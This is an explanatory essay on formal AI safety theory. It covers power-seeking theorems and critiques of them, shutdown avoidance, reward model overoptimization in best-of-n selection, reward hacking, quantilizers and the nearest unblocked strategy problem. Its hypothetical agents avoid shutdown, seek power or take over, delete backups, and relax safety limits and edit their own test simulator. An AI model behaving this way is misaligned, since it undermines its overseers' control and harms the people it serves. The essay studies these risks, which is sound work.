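- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

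Together, these axioms allow only one ranking, which is by number of options. The sets {a} and {b} rank equally by the first axiom. Adding c to both gives {a, c} and {b, c}, which rank equally by the third axiom, and repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size rank equally. The set {a, b} offers more freedom than {a} by the second axiom, and adding the same options to both shows that one more option always means more freedom.

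Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle naive. A traveller who can take a train or a red car seems to have more choice than one who can take a blue car or a red car, but counting gives both travellers two options. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu counted groups of similar options, so the two cars count as one, but someone has to decide which options are similar. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) adds that a person may feel less free with many poor options than with a few good ones.

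Counting options is even less reliable for an AI agent, because programmers decide what counts as one action. If they split the disk-space assistant's plan to delete the backups into "oldest first" and "newest first", the assistant has six plans instead of five but can't do anything new. If each tool counts as one option, an agent with only a command line has one option, even though it can run many different commands.

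We can compare two menus without counting their options if one contains everything on the other. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study rules that turn people's stated preferences into outcomes and never reward a false statement. They prove that one such rule is at least as good for a person as another, whatever anyone's preferences are, exactly when the menu it gives that person always contains the menu the other rule would give. But if the chooser is an agent with a misspecified objective, a larger menu helps it pursue that objective, which may harm the designer. Most pairs of menus can't be compared this way because each contains something the other lacks.

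### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next, so two actions with the same effect count as one. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani define it as the capacity of a channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings. If the agent used its actions to send messages to someone who saw only those readings, its empowerment would be the largest number of bits per attempt that it could send reliably.

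If each action always has the same result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results, so an agent that can reach any of ten states has 3.3 bits. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Two buttons that always work give 1 bit, but if each button does the other's job one time in ten, they give 0.53 bits.

Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead one looks. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which it differs between odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles on a long-run value. Measuring empowerment at a single later step also misses some kinds of control. Suppose an agent passes through one of two middle states and finishes in one of two end states. If its first choice settles both, it can follow two paths, and if it chooses each separately, it can follow four. In both cases, its empowerment is 1 bit at each step.

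*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures the agent's effect on the whole path, which gives 1 bit for the first agent and 2 bits for the second. But this measure still does not account for what anyone wants. The paper proves that an assistant trying to maximize a user's empowerment can prefer an interface with broad control over irrelevant details to one that lets the user achieve every goal. For example, an interface for choosing one of four documents offers 2 bits, while one with 1,000 background colours and no documents offers about 10.

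In simulations of random environments, empowerment was correlated with measures that take account of goals, but the two kinds of measure agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### POWER in a small environment

POWER is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve a goal drawn at random. For a state s and a discount factor γ, Turner and colleagues define it as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

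Here R gives the reward in each state, V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from s onwards, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns total reward into an average per step.

In their example, an agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it can't undo the choice. Each room has an upper and a lower place, and the agent can move between the two. In the right room it can stay in either place indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay only in the lower one. The reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

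| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay shut down | 1/2 |
| Left room, lower place | Stay, or alternate between the places | 7/12 to 2/3, depending on γ |
| Right room, lower place | Stay, or move up and stay there | 2/3 |

After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step, and this reward is 1/2 on average. In the right room, it can settle in whichever of two places has the higher reward. The higher of two rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, and the highest of k such rewards is k/(k + 1) on average.

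These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown ever brought a reward, shutdown would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that holds for most reward functions. They describe each possible future by the discounted time that the agent spends in each state. One set of futures *contains a copy of* another if swapping some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into a future in the first. The right room's futures contain a copy of the left room's, because each place in the left room can be swapped with the matching place in the right room. The right room also offers a future with no counterpart on the left, in which the agent stays in the upper place.

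Suppose a reward function makes going left better than going right, and we swap the rewards of the matching places. The right room now offers at least what the left room offered before the swap, and the left room offers at most what the right room offered before, so going right is now better. The swap turns each reward function that favours the left room into a different one that favours the right room. For any set of reward values, then, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour going right as going left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions".

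The same argument applies to shutdown if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, and most reward functions give some other lasting situation a higher reward. A robot with such a reward function may pass through a spot where it wouldn't want to stay forever, but it can't pass through shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

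Seeking more POWER isn't always optimal. Suppose a very patient agent can enter a one-way corridor at the first or second of its three places, and can stop at any place it reaches. Entering at the first place lets it choose from all three and gives a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for entering at the second. But the first place is the best of the three only a third of the time. The rest of the time, the agent reaches the best place sooner by entering at the second. Turner and colleagues use an example with these values to show that gaining POWER can be a detour.

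### Agents that don't find the best plan

Few trained agents behave optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to decision-makers that are *retargetable*. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if, whenever a goal leads it to choose from the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging that goal can make it choose from the larger set.

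In one example, a *Pac-Man* player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows how many of these assignments make survival more likely than death under each of four decision rules.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
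| Choose at random, strongly favouring better outcomes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Even an agent that minimizes its score usually survives, because two of the three outcomes require survival. More generally, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, then under at least n/(n + 1) of the assignments the agent is at least as likely to reach an outcome in the larger set as one in the smaller set.

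The prediction depends on whether the agent's goal is about actions or outcomes. In the opening room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has five moves. Suppose every move except climbing down leads to death. If the agent cares only about which move it makes first, four-fifths of reward assignments make it choose a fatal move. If it cares about where it ends up, most assignments make it climb down.

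Whether changing an agent's reward can redirect it also depends on the agent's skill. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave that first room, so changing its reward couldn't send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents, since people want methods that can teach many different tasks.

POWER assumes that an agent can find its best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They define a second version of POWER based on the policies that an agent can find. By this measure, a better planner has more power with the same set of actions.

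### One shutdown state and nine others

Suppose an agent can finish in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. The states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting, so only the final state matters. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is optimal with probability 9/10. This equals Turner and Tadepalli's bound for nine copies of a single state.

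If a designer removes eight of the nine other states, shutdown and the one remaining state are equally likely to be the best, so the probability that continuing is optimal falls to 1/2. The expected reward of the best available state also falls, from 10/11 to 2/3.

| States besides shutdown | Probability that continuing is optimal | Expected best reward | Average gain over certain shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
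| 99 | 99% | 0.990 | 0.490 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0 |

With n states besides shutdown, the probability that a random goal favours avoiding shutdown is n/(n + 1), and the expected best reward is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so removing states at random always lowers both. Removing 90 of 99 states lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.90 and the reward only from 0.99 to 0.91. Most of the gain in safety and most of the loss in reward come from removing the last few states. Even with one alternative to shutdown left, half of all goals favour avoiding shutdown.

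The rewards have so far represented the agent's own unknown goal, but they could also represent a user's. Suppose the user will decide tomorrow which state the agent should bring about. If the user's values for the states are also independent and uniform, the best result is worth 10/11 on average with the full menu and 2/3 with the short one. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and concludes that until then it should stay able to achieve a wide range of plausible objectives. Greater average ability therefore makes an agent more useful to someone whose goal it doesn't know yet, but also more dangerous if its goal is wrong.

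Designers can do better than removing states at random if they know something about what users want. Suppose six of the nine states are never worth anything to the user. Removing those six leaves the user's expected best result at 4/5, while the probability that an agent with a random goal prefers to continue falls from 9/10 to 3/4. If the designer removes the three useful states instead, the user's expected best result drops to 1/2, and the agent still prefers to continue with probability 6/7.

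### Lowering ability and penalizing changes in it

Giving an agent fewer options lowers its POWER before it starts work. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not change the agent's starting POWER but penalizes both gains and losses from that level, so a user who waits until tomorrow to decide can still have an agent that can reach all ten states. But an agent that starts with far too much access can keep it without a penalty.

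If the agent finds a way to reach 90 more end states, its expected best reward rises from 0.909 to 0.990, so an AUP penalty with many random auxiliary goals would be based on a rise of only 0.08. An agent that starts with one state besides shutdown and gains eight more has a rise of 0.24. The penalty is weakest for agents that already have many options because uniform rewards can never exceed 1, and these agents already get almost that much for most goals. The penalty would be larger if a few goals offered enormous rewards to an agent with more options.

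AUP also penalizes some changes that leave POWER unchanged. If the agent exchanges its ten end states for ten different ones, the best available reward for each auxiliary goal goes up or down by about 0.09 on average. POWER averages these changes, so they cancel out, while AUP adds up their sizes. The penalty therefore protects a user who needs one of the original states, which a limit on total POWER wouldn't do.

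### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner went further and predicted that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support this conclusion. Thorstad separates three claims:

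1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many agents would pursue it.
3. Many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help most people achieve their goals, and most people work for it. Few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Arguing that an AI agent would cause a catastrophe requires showing that it would seek power on that scale, which requires knowing what else the agent cares about.

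Avoiding shutdown also differs from seeking control. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it started trying. POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save whales can seek it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

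Thorstad then uses the counting argument's own reasoning to challenge it. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the ten-state example, a Dreamland of 81 states would be the best place to go with probability 81/90, which is again 9/10. If this works, designers have an easy way to make most agents stop. If it fails because the agent regards all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can't predict what the agent will do by counting states.

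The red and blue cars illustrate the same problem. The 9/10 figure assumes nine states whose rewards vary independently. If they form three groups of three, and all the states in a group have the same reward, continuing is optimal with probability 3/4. Duplicate actions don't affect POWER, but it depends on how an analyst divides the world into states and which rewards they expect to vary together.

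Thorstad's last objection is that counting rearranged rewards doesn't measure how likely a choice is. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make robbery attractive, but this person could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements in which a crime comes first, without making a crime more likely. Training also shapes an AI's values, so the share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that a trained AI will avoid it.

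Thorstad adds that language models already understand much about what people want. When asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours for research. The model can therefore recognize a terrible plan, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task.

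### How much depends on random goals

Tarsney defends part of the case for power-seeking without rearranging the rewards in a Markov decision process. On Tarsney's definition, an agent gains power when it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, plus some new ones. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the position that gives it more power. If the new distributions extend the old ones in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose more power and accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

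An agent usually has more power in this sense if it survives. Once it is destroyed, only one distribution over outcomes is possible, and it could normally have produced the same distribution by staying on and doing nothing. Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary but considers them informative, because they also predict that agents will sometimes take risks for power.

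Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and then we can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other choice lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome (utility 0) and likes the others equally (utility 1) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first choice and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome (utility 1, with 0 for the rest) gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second.

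Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it might fail and pay for the attempt. We can calculate this in the ten-state example. Suppose an attempt to avoid shutdown succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the agent with a reward of 0. The agent makes the attempt if p times its best alternative reward exceeds its reward for shutting down, which happens with probability

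p · n/(n + 1)

| Chance of success | Nine other states | One other state |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |

When the chance of success is poor, most agents in this model accept shutdown. This supports Thorstad's distinction between valuing power and pursuing it no matter what must be given up for it. It also supports Tarsney's view that the argument is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that such an agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

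The table is still based on random goals, and the defenders don't claim that real AI systems have them. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledge that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's result requires only retargetability, so it answers the objection that trained agents aren't optimal. But they concede that a reward used in training changes a neural network without necessarily becoming its goal. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, so most reward settings would produce power-seeking agents once training is good enough. Thorstad's objection applies here too, because engineers don't pick reward settings at random.

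Restricting an agent's options prevents fewer cases of shutdown avoidance when training is better. Suppose 99 of every 100 trained agents accept shutdown whenever people ask, and the other one has a random goal. With nine states available besides shutdown, 0.9 percent of all agents would avoid shutdown if they could, and with only one, 0.5 percent would. Removing the eight states therefore prevents 4 cases per 1,000 agents, compared with 400 if every agent had a random goal. Both reductions are 44 percent of the cases, and the expected value of the user's best result falls from 10/11 to 2/3 either way.

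## Choosing the best of many options by an imperfect score

More options give an agent with a random goal more reasons to avoid shutdown, but they can also lead an agent whose goal is nearly right to choose badly. Suppose an agent estimates each option's value to the designer and takes the option with the highest estimate. That option may be very good, or its estimate may be much too high. A longer list contains more good options and more large overestimates.

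### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment. In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate is right on average, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007.

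Now suppose the options differ in value. An option's score is its true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because values and errors vary equally, a high score is on average half true value and half error.

| Options | Average score of the pick | True value of the pick | Overestimate | True value if scores had no errors |
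|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A longer list increases both the overestimate and the true value of the option picked. A designer who only wants the best result should therefore keep all 1,000 options. The overestimate does harm when people also use the score to decide whether to act. If acting is worthwhile only when an option's value exceeds 2, the highest-scoring of 100 options appears to exceed that threshold by 1.55 on average but actually falls short by 0.23.

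Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In this example, that means halving every score, which removes the disappointment on average. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, an option that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected value of 1.5. One that scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6, so it is the better choice.

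### Rare disasters with the highest scores

Suppose each option also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a disaster that scores higher than every ordinary option, as deleting the backups did for the disk-space assistant. The agent then picks a disaster whenever the list contains one. With n options, the probability of this is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The last three columns of the table give the average value of the pick when a disaster costs 1, 10 or 100.

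| Options | Chance of a disaster | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 10 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.51 | 0.65 | −7.92 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.21 | −5.48 | −62.4 |

The best list is shorter when disasters are worse. It has about 25 options if a disaster causes a loss of 10, and 4 if the loss is 100.

Shortening a long list helps much more here than it did with random goals, where removing 90 of the 99 alternatives to shutdown made little difference. Cutting the list from 1,000 options to 100 lowers the chance of a disaster from 63 percent to 9.5 percent, while the true value of an ordinary pick falls only from 2.29 to 1.77.

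A list of 1,000 options was the best choice when all the errors were normal, and the worst after we added rare disasters with very high scores. If the same disasters had very low scores, the agent would almost never pick them. The risk depends on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how often very large overestimates occur and which options they affect.

### How the tail decides

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens as the list grows without limit, assuming that true values have an upper bound and that errors don't depend on them. Suppose half of all answers to a question are good (worth 1), half are bad (worth 0), and each score is again the true value plus an error. The table shows the probability that an answer with a given score is good, under three distributions of errors. Laplace errors have larger extremes than normal errors, and Cauchy errors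 have far larger extremes than either.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

If a good answer is worth 1 and a bad answer is worth 0, a good answer needs an error of 99 to score 100, and a bad answer needs an error of 100. With normal errors, an error of 100 is so much rarer than one of 99 that an answer scoring 100 is almost certainly good. With Cauchy errors, the two are about equally likely, so the score is almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones. As the list grows, the highest score rises. The chance that the top-scoring answer is good then approaches certainty with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually becomes no better than that of a random choice with Cauchy errors.

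The pick can even become worse than a random choice if bad answers have larger errors than good ones. Suppose all errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones. An answer that scores 5 is good only 1.5 percent of the time. In one simulation of this kind, Gui and colleagues found that the pick's true value fell as the list grew, even though the score ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

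Such faults are hard to find by testing short lists. If a score is wrong only for the top 1 percent of answers, the fault affects about 4 percent of picks from lists of 4 answers and 47 percent from lists of 64. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that results will keep improving beyond the longest list tested.

### Best-of-n experiments

Language-model developers often use *best-of-n selection*. A model generates n answers to a request, a second model called a *reward model* scores them, and software returns the highest-scoring one. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its scores are only a stand-in, or *proxy*, for what people want. *Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

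Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones on its choices. As n grew, the true score of the selected answer first rose and then fell, following the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here R is the gain in true score, and α and β depend on the reward model. The quantity d² is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

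The decline is slow because d grows slowly with n. If the true score peaks at 100 answers, the formula gives 92 percent of the peak gain at 1,000 answers, 56 percent at 60,000, and none at about 5 million.

Normally distributed errors can't explain this decline, because the true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have a different distribution or that another Goodhart effect was at work. For example, a proxy may match the true value for ordinary answers but not for extreme ones. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. Using a larger model to write the answers didn't noticeably change the n at which the true score peaked.

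Newer experiments often find the decline with some reward models but not with others. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose and then fell for three language models while the proxy score kept rising, so the score couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Gui and colleagues tested four other reward models on two sets of maths problems, with up to 256 answers per problem, and found no statistically clear decline when the reward models saw both the question and the answer.

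Gui and colleagues also examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing programs, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, any selection made the results worse, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. Choosing a smaller maximum n using half of the data raised correctness in the other half by about 9 points on average across the six. The data date from 2024, so newer reward models may fail less often or on other tasks.

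More training data lets designers search longer lists. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the largest possible gain is proportional to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, leaving out constants. Once K exceeds log M, more search can't raise this limit, so the designer needs more comparisons. The best true score in their experiments closely followed the predicted √log M, even when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a formula with log M fitted almost as well. The true judge was again a reward model, so neither experiment shows directly how people would rate the answers.

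Developers can also change the selection rule. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged answers by how often they win a comparison against another answer. Ordinary best-of-n selection was still vulnerable by this measure, but they proposed a variant that provably eliminates the vulnerability. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes a more pessimistic score.

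### Can a restricted set of policies make a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely replace the true reward with a proxy. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if one policy in the set scores higher than another on the first reward but lower on the second. If the set contains no such pair of policies, an agent that improves its proxy reward can never reduce its true reward.

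The disk-space assistant's plans A, B and C free 10, 30 and 60 gigabytes and are worth 2, 5 and 9 to the company. Both measures rank these plans in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable on this short list. Adding D or E makes it hackable, because each frees more space than C but harms the company.

The proxy also becomes hackable if the assistant may choose at random between A, B and C. Suppose it picks A 58 percent of the time and C the other 42 percent. On average it then frees 31 gigabytes, which is more than plan B frees, but the average value is 4.94, slightly less than plan B's. Random choices can produce almost any compromise between plans, so the two measures have to agree on how much better each plan is as well as on the order.

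Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Over all *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Keeping only policies that are close to the best, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because the probabilities can still vary slightly.

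On a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, provided that their *visit counts* (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem left out. It also shows that the result doesn't carry over to agents with the right reward but a wrong model of how the world works. On some finite sets, every model that ranks the policies differently from the true model either treats them all as equal or reverses the order of some pair.

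The theorem proves that a safe proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe if its only choice for each room is whether to clean it. Rewarding it only for the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

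A finite set can also be far too large to check. An agent with five actions in each of 100 states has about 10⁷⁰ policies that never act at random. The company's full list of five plans was already finite, so the benefit came from removing D and E.

This definition is very strict. It counts the loss of 0.06 in the example above, although an assistant that always took the highest-scoring plan would still choose C, the best of the three. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict standard because training may stop at a policy that isn't optimal, and nobody can predict which one. They acknowledge that hackability doesn't mean an agent will find the harmful policy. They conclude that designers need to limit either the set of policies or how hard the agent optimizes.

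### Limiting how hard an agent searches

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that optimizes a fixed proxy over a vast number of outcomes. In its model, random or simple behaviour is harmless because causing a catastrophe takes skill. For example, a random program is unlikely to damage a power grid, but a skilled agent rewarded for fewer outages might relax the safety limits that cause protective shutdowns, and then change the simulator that tests its code.

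They prove that a safe proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. They argue that this amount is impossibly large in practice, but the theorem doesn't imply this for every p and D. If p is one in a million and D is 4 bits, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but each group still reveals nothing about the others.

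Even with very little information, some proxy provably improves on the harmless starting behaviour if the agent stays close enough to that behaviour. A designer may therefore get useful work from an imperfect proxy by limiting the agent's search.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed an agent that limits its search in a precise way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this *quantilizer* as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. It works as follows:

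1. The designer supplies a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as how often people would take each action in the same situation.
2. The agent ranks the actions by score.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together have a probability of q under γ.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With q at 1, the agent simply imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer.

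The kept actions have a total probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes the total 1. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. A cap on spending, by comparison, helps only if the company knows whether the danger comes from spending too much or too little.

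Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. The one with the highest score does 1,000 units of harm, and the rest do none. A random choice does 1 unit of harm on average, while a maximizer does 1,000. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer picks randomly from the top 100 actions, so it does 10 units of harm on average, which is the limit. If the harmful action were outside the top 100, the quantilizer would do no harm.

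Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee if the n options are drawn from the trusted distribution. The chance that an action appears among them is at most n times its probability in one draw, so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw from that distribution. The table compares the two methods using the earlier example, where one option in a thousand is disastrous and scores highest.

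| Method | True value without disasters | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.0% |
| Best of 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1.88 | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 2.38 | 100% |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% |

At the same risk of 1 percent, the quantilizer gets somewhat more value than best-of-10 selection. Taylor proved that no other method can get a higher expected score with the same guaranteed limit on harm. If q is 0.001, however, the top fraction contains only disasters, so the quantilizer always picks one. The guarantee then gives no protection, because it allows up to 1,000 times the harm of the trusted distribution.

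A program can approximate a quantilizer without listing every action. If q is 0.1, it can draw 100 actions from the trusted distribution and pick at random from the 10 with the highest scores. The limit on expected harm still holds.

### What quantilizers cost and where they fail

A quantilizer does not always take the best action it finds, so it loses some usefulness. With q at 0.1, the average true value of its choices is 1.24, while the best of 1,000 options would be worth 2.29 if there were no disasters. It loses the most usefulness on hard problems. If only one in a million of the plans that people would try cures a disease, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 finds a cure at most once in 100,000 attempts. It can find one reliably only if q is about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the ordinary harm.

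The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. A designer might train a model to imitate people, but the model's mistakes would then be part of the distribution. If people would never take some disastrous action but the model takes it one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take it one time in 1,000. For tasks that nobody has done before, there may be no human behaviour to imitate.

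MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires one particular action today and another tomorrow. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 can make each action ten times as likely, so the combination can become 100 times as likely. After ten decisions, the factor can reach 10 billion. The designer could instead apply the quantilizer to the whole ten-step plan, or keep the total factor at 10 by setting q to about 0.79 for each decision. With q that high, the agent would do little more than avoid the lowest-scoring fifth of actions at each step.

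Ordinary actions can also have large effects that cancel out on average. Suppose half of the actions in the trusted distribution each save a life through some unforeseen chain of events, and the other half each cause a death. A random choice does no net harm on average, but its expected harm is half a death if the lives saved aren't counted. If the harmful actions happened to score higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 would pick only from those. Its expected harm would be one death, which is within the limit of twice the ordinary harm, but it would no longer save any lives to offset that harm.

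Under some safeguards, an agent only has to reach a satisfactory score, which it could do by building a maximizer and letting it take over. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people in its position would rarely do it, because it is at most 1/q times as likely as they are to take any given action. If people in its position often hand decisions to powerful optimizers, the quantilizer may do so too.

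## When blocking an action does not block the outcome

A quantilizer avoids harm by limiting its search, so it misses some of the best plans. A designer could instead let the agent search freely and remove each harmful plan as it turns up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, warned that the agent will often then choose a slightly different plan that is just as harmful. He called this plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

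### Patches and the next-best plan

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers patch a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy, and each patch works until the AI thinks of more options. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine. After they penalize every known drug, it plans to research a new one, and later to pay people to administer heroin.

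A harmful plan ranks first because some feature of it scores well, and similar plans usually share that feature. In the story, the programmers notice every plan before the AI carries it out, which would be hard in practice. Suppose ten variants of a harmful plan score higher than the best harmless plan, and the programmers have an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one in time. Their chance of catching all ten is only about 35 percent.

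The entry expects the problem under three conditions:

- The agent searches for plans that meet some criterion, so if one plan is blocked, it may find another that meets the same criterion.
- There are too many similar plans for the designers to be sure that they have described them all.
- The designers can't state exactly what they value.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition. The board has only nine squares, so designers who forbid the centre can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has too many positions to check, but programmers can state exactly what counts as a win, so they don't have to forbid bad moves one at a time.

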